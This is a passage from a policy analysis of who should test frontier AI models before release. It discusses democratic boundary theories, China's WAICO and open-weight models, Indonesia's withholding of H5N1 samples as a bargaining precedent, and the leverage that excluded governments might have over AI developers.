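The Global Digital Justice Forum replies that powerful countries have "arm-twisted" developing ones into unfair digital trade deals. It does not name a case, but the general point is plausible because a poor country under pressure to catch up has little bargaining power. A government may also buy freely and later find that it cannot afford to leave. Even so, "dependence" is usually the more accurate word, and it describes the June cut-off without a comparison to empire.

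Even if Kenya freely signs a contract with Anthropic, that also does not mean Kenyans consent to attacks that someone else carries out with Anthropic's model. For pre-deployment testing, the danger of such attacks matters more than the terms of sale, and the affected-interests argument already covers it.

### Who counts, and who speaks for them

If everyone with something at stake in a decision deserves a say in it, almost everyone deserves a say in almost every decision. A frontier model may affect all 193 UN members, and they cannot all test it in the few weeks before a launch.

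One reply is to count only serious effects. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* limits the principle to people's essential interests in developing themselves and governing their own lives. This would exclude a Brazilian who merely dislikes a chatbot's tone, but would probably include one whose local hospital could be shut down with a model's help. Because nearly every country has hospitals, the limit reduces the kinds of harm that count much more than the number of countries that could claim a say.

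Another reply is to give more influence to those with more at stake. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, examine a rule that weights each person's vote in proportion to how much a decision affects her interests compared with other people's. Under this rule, if a model put everyone in the world at equal risk, India would get about twenty times Britain's weight because it has about twenty times as many people.

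Angell and Huseby also discuss Goodin and Ana Tanasoca's idea of giving everyone the same total voting power to spread over decisions as they like. Barbados might then use most of its votes on tests for bank hacking, and Kenya on child safety. This seems more practical than trying to measure how much each country has at stake, but somebody would still have to decide which questions went to a vote.

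In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, Miller finds both the affected-interests and all-subjected principles unsatisfactory because theorists have concentrated on who decides. He would settle that question together with where a decision applies and which issues are open for decision. His approach suits testing well, since Kenya could help choose which mobile-money frauds a test covers without getting a say over OpenAI's launch date.

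Premise 5, that governments can speak for their people, is also doubtful. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe a facial recognition system in Buenos Aires that officials could legally use only to find listed fugitives. Court-ordered examinations in 2022 showed that it had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. A child-welfare model that their organisation audited elsewhere in Latin America in practice detected poverty. The audit report, delivered in March 2020, has never been published.

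A government with this kind of record might use a seat among the testers to protect itself. It would still have good reason to care whether a model could hack its central bank, and its people share that interest. Their interests overlap much less on surveillance or political speech. The case for government representation is therefore strongest for hacking and biological weapons, the same dangers that make other states most reluctant to share access.

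Civil society groups could fill some of the gap. Two of them brought the challenge that ended with the Buenos Aires system being declared unconstitutional. The Alliance wants such groups to have a role separate from that of companies. But nobody elected the Alliance either, and some of its priorities, such as less emphasis on future risks, would make frontier testing less likely. Publishing test results helps because it gives citizens evidence to use against a government that ignores them.

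### Why a say need not mean a test

People influence many technical decisions without doing the technical work. A parliament can set the standard for a new medicine without running the clinical trial. Brazil could likewise help decide how much hacking ability is too much for a publicly released model, and leave the measuring to AISI.

A say in decisions is less useful to those who cannot check the facts. Adan and colleagues cite Marie-Therese Png's "paradox of participation", in which governance initiatives formally include people from the Global South but exclude them from setting priorities and allocating resources. If only AISI and OpenAI know how close a model came to a limit, a government that helped set the limit cannot tell whether anyone applied it.

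Detailed reports and a right to question the testers would solve much of this problem. Separate access becomes important if a government has good reason to doubt the testers' answers, or if the existing testers refuse to investigate a danger it cares about. Pakistan, for example, may never accept an American assurance about an American model, but it might accept one from a tester it had helped to choose. That arrangement would not require giving every government with doubts its own access to the model.

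Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, makes a more basic challenge by rejecting both the affected-interests and all-subjected principles as general rules. Few people have more at stake in a university appointment than the candidates, yet nobody thinks they should vote on it. In her view, who should decide depends on the purpose of the activity, the values involved and what is feasible. Universities let a lecturer set her own exam largely because this tends to produce the best exams. Affected interests matter more to how people decide than to who decides, since decision-makers should usually take those interests into account.

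By this reasoning, Britain and the United States could reserve testing for themselves if they did it best and took Kenyans' interests seriously. This is a good argument against a universal right to test. But if good results are what justify the arrangement, outsiders need to be able to see them. CAISI has disclosed little about its pre-release tests, though AISI publishes more.

Whether testing is good enough also depends on whom it is meant to protect. Tests that miss failures in Telugu are inadequate if the aim is to protect everyone a model might harm. Other governments have little reason to accept testing as a substitute for their own if it exists mainly for American national security.

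Valentini also considers cases where someone changes terms that other people relied on. As an Italian living in Britain, she minded being excluded from the Brexit referendum more than from the 2016 American election, although she thought the election had larger consequences. Britain could feasibly have let long-term EU residents vote, and it seemed to be changing the terms on which they had moved there. Foreign customers who lost Fable 5 overnight in June 2026 could make a similar complaint. That complaint would support notice and written terms for users, and perhaps consultation on export rules, but it isn't relevant to who tests the next model.

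### What kind of participation the arguments support

*Democratising AI* (2023) defines legitimacy as acceptance that a decision-making process was fair and well considered, even among people who disagree with the outcome. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds that democratic procedures will probably look different internationally than within a country. A fair process for testing models therefore doesn't have to resemble a global election or give every government the same role.

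Governments' strongest claim is to information, because they are affected. The number of countries is hardly an obstacle, since a public report costs about the same to produce for 193 governments as for ten. The Forum suggests as a model the Aarhus Convention, a European environmental treaty that gives the public rights to information, participation and access to justice. For frontier models, timing would matter as much as content, since a report published after a launch cannot influence it. Testers would have to withhold some details about weapons and safeguards, but they could still disclose which dangers they examined and whether the model passed.

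The case for consultation is nearly as strong, provided that testers are required to respond. They could ask governments once or twice a year which local dangers to cover, then explain which suggestions they rejected and why. This would avoid delaying each release to wait for comments from 193 ministries.

A vote on standards is harder to justify today, mainly because the Network's guidance is not binding and British and American testing is voluntary. The case for a vote would be much stronger if passing a test became a condition for selling a model worldwide, or if a treaty required countries to follow a common standard. People in those countries would then be subject to the standard as well as affected by it, so both principles would support giving them a vote through their governments.

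The two arguments support giving a government testing access when a model poses a serious danger to its people that existing testers will not examine, or when it cannot get an answer from any tester it has reason to trust. They do not establish access as a right of every affected state. A regional team might satisfy several governments. Its terms would also matter. Adan and colleagues argue that access without control over priorities, methods and publication can reproduce dependence. A government that could query an unreleased model but could not choose its own questions or publish the answers would have very little say in the testing.

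## China's offer to countries left out

China offers other governments membership of a new AI organisation that any state can join, and powerful models that anyone can download. Neither includes pre-release testing of Chinese models. The models are still valuable to a government without testing access, because once they are public it can examine them more deeply than AISI is publicly known to have examined any closed American model.

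### From proposal to membership

Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025, along with a thirteen-point plan for AI governance, according to the Carnegie Endowment. On 17 June 2026, while the G7 was discussing "trusted partners" for American models, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, invited every country to join WAICO. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presented the plan that day as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide.

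Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference there the next day. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO is outside the UN system, Caixin Global (2026) noted.

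Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed together on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). WAICO had 38 members by mid-August, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 of them in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Sixteen are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya, the only one of the 37 that also belongs to the Network.

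India, Nigeria and Argentina are not on the list. Outlook Business's *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* describes India's absence as a decision to stay out.

### What the agreement gives members

WAICO's admission process is much clearer than the Network's. Any state can apply, the agreement sets no criteria, and a Council of the member states approves applications, according to an article-by-article analysis by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. The Council tries to decide by consensus. If it can't, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 38 countries ratified, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could then pass a decision, so other members could outvote China, at least under the formal rules.

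The organisation's functions include matching members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, building skills, coordinating technical standards, and encouraging open-source development. It can deal only with civilian AI. Magliveras does not list testing models or getting access to unreleased ones among its functions. The Council can create subsidiary bodies, so members could vote to set up a testing group. But the agreement binds states, not companies, so the group would still need Moonshot or Alibaba to hand over a model, or the Chinese government to make them do so.

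The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and three days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was the first to do so. Xinhua reported that he promised to get the organisation running and to concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. With three members, two would be a quorum, and Magliveras warns that starting with so few members would defeat the purpose of an international organisation.

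So far, China itself has made the more concrete promises. It plans about 5,000 training places through cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and ASEAN, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). If some of these places went to security specialists, they could help fill the shortage of testers in Africa, but there is no public sign that China intends this. CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, sees WAICO mostly as a way to group together AI projects that China was already running with individual countries.

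### How China examines its own models

The Chinese government checks AI services before launch, mainly for content. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

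Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the company, or a firm it hires, writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination and leaking trade secrets. At least 90% of the answers sampled must be acceptable. The company also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled.

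China's pre-launch check has legal force, unlike Britain's, but it tests for something different. A chatbot could pass by refusing to discuss banned subjects and still be very good at hacking into banks. The measures also exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public. A national framework published in 2025 recognises the danger of AI helping people make biological or chemical weapons, but it is only guidance. No known public account describes Chinese officials testing an unreleased model for hacking ability, as AISI does, though they may do so in private.

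No foreign government is known to take part in China's pre-deployment testing of AI models. China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, CnAISDA, is a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government, according to the Carnegie Endowment. It could discuss testing methods with a Kenyan or Brazilian institute, but it does not govern AI, so it probably could not promise them access to a model.

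No Chinese developer is publicly known to have let a foreign government test a model before release either, so Britain and the United States are in the same position as Kenya with Chinese models. The only sign of change involves the United States. In July, Kommersant's *Shanghai Symphony* (2026) reported that American and Chinese officials planned to meet in September to work out common approaches to the risks of the most advanced models. Even if those talks led to some exchange of test results, WAICO's other members would not be taking part.

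### What open-weight models change

Most Chinese AI laboratories release their models with open weights, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). A government that no developer will deal with can therefore have the deepest kind of access to these models, with nobody monitoring its tests or able to stop them.

Testers need computers that can run the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released just before the Shanghai conference, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to four bits per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Testers would probably use three servers with eight processors each. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per processor, 400 hours of testing would cost $28,800, or about 4% of the first-year budget estimated above for a small African team. Retraining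 the model would cost far more, but India's public computing facility could handle either task.

Open weights don't come with everything a tester might want, since developers often keep back their training data and internal test results.

The bigger limitation is that testing after release may come too late. If a team in Nairobi found that a new open-weight model from Moonshot gave real help in making a pathogen, Moonshot could fix the next version, and Kenya could warn its hospitals and other governments. But thousands of people might already have copies, and no one could shut those off the way Anthropic shut off Fable 5. Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, yet open-weight models are the ones that no foreign government is known to test in time.

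Testing a model after its release is still useful for defence. A criminal who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and use it without being monitored or banned, which is much harder with a hosted American model. A government that tests open-weight models learns what capabilities such a criminal has now. It can also run a model on its own machines to look for flaws in its own software, so an agency like CERT-In could check sensitive code too.

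### How far behind they are

At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the strongest American ones. In August, Kimi K3 ranked third among models on the Vals Index, behind two Claude models, according to Chatham House. That is close to the top, but the ranking does not measure the gap in months.

The four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured is more useful here because it covers hacking. Applied to the restricted models, it gives rough dates:

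| American model | Launched | Open-weight equivalent expected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August to November 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | October 2026 to January 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January to April 2027 |

These dates are extrapolated from older models. The lag had been shrinking, so open-weight models could catch up sooner, but they could take longer to match a restricted model that was an unusually large advance. If the dates are about right, a government relying on open-weight models in December 2026 could examine a model like Mythos Preview and perhaps one like Mythos 5, but would have to wait until 2027 for one like Astra, when AISI will probably be testing Astra's successors.

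### Pressure to choose

The US government has treated WAICO as a rival camp. In August the State Department drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. The draft warned that joining China's framework would probably exclude them from the American-led coalition, which includes Pax Silica, the supply-chain group that India belongs to. It said, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," according to a Reuters story that ChinaTechNews carried under the title *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). Kazakhstan was the only country then known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO.

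China's foreign ministry replied that it did not want countries divided into camps. Its spokesman Lin Jian said each country could choose its partners according to its own needs, ChinaTechNews reported in *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026). That position is easy for China to take, since it is trying to win over countries that already have American ties, but it is also closer than the US position to what many of those countries want.

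Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at the launch and said WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI, though his country stayed in the American group. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, signed the agreement two months before he warned the Security Council about gatekeeping. Mongolia's former president, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, wanted countries to be able to use AI and profit from it before regulating it. "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning," he said in Shanghai, according to Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*. None of the three is reported to have asked to test Chinese models.

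The American draft concerned Pax Silica, not the Network, so Kenya can presumably keep its seats in both the Network and WAICO. If Washington extended the same reasoning to the Network, Kenya, its only African member, would have to choose between it and WAICO.

### An alternative or a second sphere

Whether China offers a real alternative depends on what a government is missing.

| | The Network | WAICO | Open-weight models |
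|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | No published rules | Open to all states, subject to Council approval | Download |
| Testing access before release | None through membership | None in the agreement | None |
| Defensive use | None through membership | None guaranteed | Yes, on one's own computers |
| Say in the rules | Help in writing non-binding guidance | A vote in the Council | None |

Open-weight models are a good substitute for Mythos for defensive use, and a better one each month. They also weaken part of the security case for exclusion. It is harder to argue that Brazil's testers can't be trusted with supervised access to a hacking model if they will be able to download an equally capable one six months later and use it unsupervised. Open-weight models don't weaken that argument for the first six months, before the equivalent model is available.

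If WAICO starts working, it could give its members more say in the rules than the Network gives outsiders. SESEC leaves open whether the result will be genuine pluralism or the spread of Chinese standards. The spread of Chinese standards seems more likely at first, because China proposed the organisation, hosts it and builds most of the best models among its members, while most other members have few experts who could challenge its proposals. Members would still have a vote, which Brazil and Indonesia do not have in the Network.

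In pre-deployment testing, the Chinese sphere has the same limits as the American one and is less open about them. AISI publishes many of its findings on American models, but nobody outside China can read a comparable official report on a Chinese model before or soon after its launch.

The supply of open-weight models is not guaranteed either. In the weeks around Wang Yi's invitation, officials led by China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The talks covered unreleased models, according to China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026). The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that worries about American models such as Mythos had made Beijing more protective of its own. The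 limits could apply to both open and closed models, but they might cover only future models or never take effect, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026).

One of WAICO's functions is to encourage open-source development, but no article that Magliveras describes would stop China from imposing such limits on fellow members. Those members would then depend on Beijing for new models, much as Anthropic's foreign customers depend on Washington. Unlike those customers, a government that had already downloaded Kimi K3 could keep using it.

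## Indonesia's withheld flu viruses and the bargaining power of excluded states

In late 2006 Indonesia stopped giving the World Health Organization (WHO) samples of H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Indonesia wanted access to the vaccines that foreign companies were making from such samples. In 2011 the WHO's member states adopted a framework under which companies that receive flu samples promise vaccines, medicines or technology in return. This is an encouraging precedent for governments that depend on a technology they don't control, but few of them have anything in AI as indispensable as those samples. Access to a large market comes closest, though a government could probably use it more easily to get a test report after a model's launch than to join the testing beforehand.

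### From refusal to negotiation

For about fifty years, countries had sent flu samples to laboratories working with the WHO, which used them to track changes in the virus and prepare vaccines. Fidler (2008) reports in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* that Indonesia withheld its samples after an Australian company developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given the WHO. The WHO also acknowledged that there had been patent applications on modified versions of shared samples without the supplying countries' consent. The virologist Malik Peiris recalled in *One world, one health* that Indonesia could not afford the vaccine.

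Indonesia claimed sovereignty over the samples because they came from its territory. It borrowed the idea from the Convention on Biological Diversity, which lets states decide who may use their genetic resources and on what terms. Fidler considers the basic claim plausible, since no treaty obliged countries to share flu samples when the dispute began. But he thinks the convention was a poor fit because it protects plants and animals that a country has conserved or cultivated, while H5N1 had spread into Indonesia and everyone wanted to get rid of it.

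The main objection was that without samples from Indonesia, one of the countries worst hit by H5N1, scientists could miss a dangerous change in the virus and fall behind on tests and vaccines. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* called the refusal "distressing and potentially dangerous". The American delegation to the WHO argued that withholding samples would also violate new international health rules due to take effect in June 2007. The rules required states to share "public health information" but did not expressly mention samples, so lawyers could read them either way.

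In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, make and stockpile vaccines. Indonesia held out. In May the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members sit, asked the WHO to create a vaccine stockpile, plan for affordable distribution and draft new terms for sharing samples. A working group with four states from each of the WHO's six regions would help rewrite the rules. Within about six months, Indonesia had won developing countries a say in the rules, but no vaccine yet. In September it sent samples from two fatal cases without dropping its demands, and the talks continued until 2011.

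The refusal was probably not the only cause of the 2011 framework. Health experts had recognised the vaccine problem before 2006, and the vaccine shortage during the 2009 flu pandemic showed that it was real. But Fidler thought the refusal changed the politics of the issue, and Peter Horby, another flu researcher, said in *One world, one health* that it forced people to think about sharing the benefits fairly.

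### What companies owe under the 2011 framework

Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, a company that wants samples from the WHO's flu network signs a contract called *SMTA 2*. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six commitments. Two are donating at least 10% of its vaccine output during a pandemic and reserving at least 10% for the WHO at affordable prices, though the WHO may negotiate either figure between 5 and 20%. The other four are donating antiviral drugs, reserving them, licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries for a fair royalty, and licensing it to them royalty-free. Makers of other products, such as test kits, choose one commitment from a similar list.

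The companies that use the network also pay the WHO a total of $28 million a year, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. The table shows the results from WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*.

| What companies owe | Terms | Result after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Usually 10% of output, donated or at affordable prices | About 11% of future pandemic production promised |
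| Antiviral drugs | Amount negotiated with each company | Up to 5 million courses of treatment promised |
| Test kits | Amount negotiated with each company | 250,000 promised by December 2025 |
| Money | $28 million a year in total | $350 million collected, and 86 countries supported |

So far only the money has arrived, because the products aren't due until the next flu pandemic. Eleven percent of vaccine production is also not much for developing countries, which have more than 80% of the world's people. The contracts bind companies but not the governments of the countries where their factories are. India, for example, held back exports of Covid vaccines for months in 2021. Anthropic's foreign customers had the same problem in June 2026, when Anthropic was willing to supply them but received an order from its own government.

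The $350 million comes to less than $300,000 a year for each of the 86 countries, even before subtracting the WHO's administrative costs. Still, the companies paid nothing for samples before Indonesia's refusal, and they have now signed more than 100 contracts. In 2019 the WHO's members also extended the signing requirement to some cases where companies use the samples only indirectly, according to WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022).

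Indonesia mostly wanted vaccines. In AI, the nearest equivalent is defensive use of a restricted model, or money to build a testing team. The 2011 contract does not let a developing country inspect a company's vaccine before it goes on sale, so the framework is a weaker precedent for testing access than for either of these.

### The unfinished pandemic annex

The 2011 framework covers only influenza, so it did not help when Covid-19 arrived and rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement. Under it, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their output of vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as donations, according to the Qatari newspaper The Peninsula. Negotiators left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, without which the agreement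 can't operate.

The annex was still unfinished in early December 2026 after nine rounds of talks since July 2025, but the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress following the last one, in November, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Three more rounds are planned for January to March, and governments aim to finish in time for the Assembly in May 2027.

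The hardest dispute is over contracts. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that more than 80 states, many of them African, proposed standard contracts in December 2025 that would tie access to enforceable obligations from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries worried that this would slow early research, burden small companies and drive users to get samples elsewhere. The Assembly has since told negotiators to develop binding contracts, so the dispute is now mainly about what they should contain and when they should apply.

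Governments also disagree about who should hold the samples and the genetic data. The African group wants countries or regions to keep them and grant access through a WHO-coordinated network. The EU would rather connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules. According to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), governments also haven't decided which pathogens the annex will cover or whether to leave out influenza, which has its own framework.

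Indonesia is still making its old argument. At the November talks, it said on behalf of a group of mostly developing countries that no country wanted its pandemic response to "depend on charity", according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026).

### Why withholding worked

Indonesia's refusal to share its virus samples gave it bargaining power because scientists needed them, could not easily replace them, and could not get them without the government's consent. Other countries had H5N1 too, but flu viruses change as they spread, so a sample from Vietnam could not show how the virus was changing in Java.

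Brazil's bargaining power over Zika samples depended on foreign researchers having no other source. In 2016 Brazilian law restricted the transfer of virus samples abroad, and foreign researchers had to negotiate for them. The negotiations became redundant once the virus reached Puerto Rico, an American territory, where US government scientists could collect their own samples, according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*.

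Genetic sequencing has weakened this kind of bargaining further. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and vaccine makers abroad used it to start work. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing from the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, Love (2026) therefore advises governments not to rely on control over pathogens. He thinks they have more reliable power over manufacturers when they authorise and buy finished products, because they don't then have to prove which sample a company used.

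Cullinan reports that Pakistan answered a similar argument in November, saying that being able to find a sequence somewhere was not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access. That is a good reason for companies to prefer an official system, but it doesn't show that they would accept expensive terms to use one. Love's argument is stronger on bargaining power, and it applies well to AI, where governments have little control over what goes into a frontier model but much more over its sale.

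### What excluded states hold

The same three conditions can be applied to what excluded governments might withhold from AI developers.

| What a state might use | Do developers need it? | Is it hard to replace? | Does the state control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large market | Yes, for growth | Yes | Largely |
| A small market | Barely | No | Largely |
| Local data and languages | For good local products | Partly | Only official records |
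| Data workers | Yes, somewhere | Usually not | Hardly |
| Critical minerals | Indirectly, through chips and other hardware | Some are | Often |
| The option of Chinese models | No, but they could lose customers to them | Not applicable | Only for models already downloaded |

A government can bargain with access to its market by forbidding a company to sell a model there or by refusing to buy it for its own offices. Losing a market as big as India's would hurt Anthropic's business, but losing Barbados's hardly would. Government purchases may be easier to withhold, because a ministry can decline to sign a contract and leave its citizens free to use the product.

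Developers can collect much of what people write in Hausa or Telugu from the public internet, and can hire speakers who live abroad, as Canada's institute did for the joint tests. Governments can, however, withhold hospital files, court records and the archives of state broadcasters. These would be valuable to a company building a medical chatbot for Nigeria. But a frontier model doesn't need any of them to be able to hack a bank, so a developer is unlikely to trade early access to its model for them.

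People in Kenya, India and the Philippines label examples and rate answers for AI companies. Their labor fails the second condition because the companies can move much of it elsewhere. In March 2024 Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, stopped offering work in Kenya, and Kenyans who had relied on it lost their income. A government that ordered its citizens to stop this work would cause the same loss. Governments would make better use of what power they have by setting a joint minimum wage across several countries, though this would improve pay without giving anyone access to a model.

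Data workers have a stronger moral claim to reward than Indonesia had to its viruses. Kenyan workers made the labelled data that companies use, whereas the Indonesian government, as Fidler points out, had not created H5N1. But Indonesia had something its counterparts could not get elsewhere, and that decided the bargaining.

The Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) and South Africa have both raised their minerals at the UN, and the DRC has shown that it can restrict supply. It suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 to raise the price, then replaced the ban with quotas that October. The DRC is also a leading source of tantalum, which is used in small electronic components, including those in servers. South Africa mines most of the world's platinum and ruthenium, which are both used in hard disks.

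However, the link between mined minerals and frontier models is indirect, especially for cobalt, which goes mainly into batteries. Electronics companies need little tantalum and can stockpile it. The Congolese state's control over supply is also uncertain, because M23 rebels seized the mining town of Rubaya, a major source of tantalum ore, in 2024.

Control of minerals can still win concessions from a superpower. After China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025, the United States suspended one of its own export-control rules as part of a truce. But China does most of the world's rare-earth refining and much of the mining, so buyers had no real alternative. Congo sends much of its cobalt to China for processing, which leaves China in the stronger position. Jahangir and Hendrix report that South Africa's foreign minister called for more "beneficiation", meaning processing minerals at home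 before exporting them. That could give African governments more bargaining power, but building refineries takes years.

Chinese models make it easier for a government to refuse an American product, although they are not something it can withhold. A threat to stop using American models is more believable if hospitals and banks can run a downloaded Chinese model the next day. American developers would lose sales, and Washington would lose influence. The threat is weaker when the government's aim is to test an American model for hacking ability, because switching suppliers does not stop criminals from using that model. Switching also gives up whatever influence the government had as a customer.

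### If a regional bloc demanded a test report

Suppose ten countries agree that companies may not sell a frontier model in any of them without a report from testers the bloc has approved. A developer makes $20 million a year in profit there and launches one major model a year. Helping the testers costs it $2 million, and each week's delay to a worldwide launch costs $12 million. With these invented figures, the developer can profit from helping the testers if the bloc accepts the report after the model launches elsewhere. If waiting for the report delayed the worldwide launch by two weeks, the developer would do better to leave the bloc's market.

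| What the bloc requires | Developer's annual profit from staying | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| A report within three months after launch | $18 million | Comply |
| A report before sales start in the bloc | A little under $18 million | Launch elsewhere first |
| A report before launch anywhere, adding two weeks | A loss of $6 million | Withdraw |
| Tests alongside the British institute's, with no delay | $18 million | Comply, if it trusts the testers |

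Delaying a launch costs the developer money worldwide, while leaving the bloc costs it only its profit there. A two-week delay would be worthwhile only if the bloc were worth at least $26 million a year to the developer, or $52 million if it launched two major models a year. The bloc would therefore do better to ask to join the existing testing period than to ask for extra time. That would save the developer $24 million, though it would still have to trust the testers with an unreleased model.

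Before withdrawing, the developer would probably try something cheaper. It could offer the British institute's report instead of a new one, which would save money but not cover local languages and frauds. It could keep selling an older model in the bloc while selling the new one elsewhere. Or it could look for one member willing to act separately from the others. A government that wanted the investment might let the company in, and resellers there could then serve customers in the other nine countries.

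The developer could also ask the US government for help. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A bloc of ten poorer countries would find that kind of pressure harder to resist than Canada did, especially if some depended on American aid or security guarantees.

Regulators have won concessions from AI companies. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, then restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. In July 2024 Brazil's regulator stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilians' personal data, and Meta suspended some of its AI tools there. The regulator lifted its ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to tell users about the training and make it easier to opt out.

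Both cases suggest that a temporary withdrawal can be part of the bargaining. But the companies gave up little. A privacy notice is easy to provide, whereas early access to a model that can hack exposes a developer to theft and perhaps to a dispute with its own government. Italy also drew bargaining power from EU law, and Brazil from its population of more than 200 million.

If the developer did leave, some customers would still reach its model through a VPN or an app built abroad. Others would turn to Chinese models. The bloc could require reports on those too, and would have to if safety was its real concern, but it could not stop people from downloading open-weight models. Its demand would therefore work best on hosted products sold to banks, telephone companies and ministries, because these customers sign contracts and can't easily hide what they use.

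A country with its own capacity can hold out longer in negotiations. *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations* finds that Brazil's public investment in health and drug production supports a stronger position in benefit-sharing talks, and that legislation alone does not guarantee a fair share. The same is probably true of AI. A bloc with a few competent testers could examine a model as soon as it received one, while a bloc without them would be demanding a report that none of its members could write or check.

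### What withholding costs

Indonesia took a considerable risk with its own people by withholding samples. If H5N1 had begun to spread easily between humans in Java, Indonesians would have been among the first to die, and the lack of samples could have delayed a warning and a vaccine for everyone. Indonesia could not have known in 2006 that no such pandemic would come. The benefits of its decision went to developing countries in general, including those that had kept sharing their samples.

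A government that shuts out an AI model harms fewer outsiders than one that withholds flu viruses, because most of the harm falls on its own people. A clinic might lose a translation tool, and programmers might lose an assistant that their competitors abroad still have. Losing defensive uses would do the most harm, since attackers elsewhere would keep the model while local banks could no longer use it to find their own security weaknesses. A ban on government purchases of new models, with an exception for cybersecurity, would do less harm but also put less pressure on the developer.

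Withholding minerals does wider damage. Miners lose wages, the treasury loses revenue, and carmakers with no influence over AI testing pay more for batteries. Withholding language data mainly hurts the people who speak the language, because developers would have less material for training safeguards in it.

A long refusal would also be less effective with AI models than with flu viruses. Indonesia waited more than four years for the framework, and flu was still a threat when it was adopted. A dispute over a particular AI model would be pointless after four years, since better models would have replaced it within months. An excluded government would need to bargain for standing terms that cover each new model, as the flu contracts cover each new strain.

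The closest thing in AI to a virus sample may be evidence of an attack. If criminals used a model to break into a Nigerian bank, investigators could find a technique nobody had seen before in the bank's records. The developer of a hosted model would have some of this evidence in its logs, but with an open-weight model the victim might have the only copy. Nigeria could refuse to share the records until it received something in return, and they would give it more bargaining power than most of its other assets. But until Nigeria shared them, banks in Ghana and Kenya would be open to the same attack.

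## Designs for bringing more governments into testing

A government with some bargaining power still has to decide what to ask for. Researchers and diplomats have proposed arrangements that range from publishing test results in a common format to creating an international agency with inspection powers. To see how these differ, suppose a developer gives outsiders four weeks of access to a new model before release, and thirty governments want to take part in the testing.

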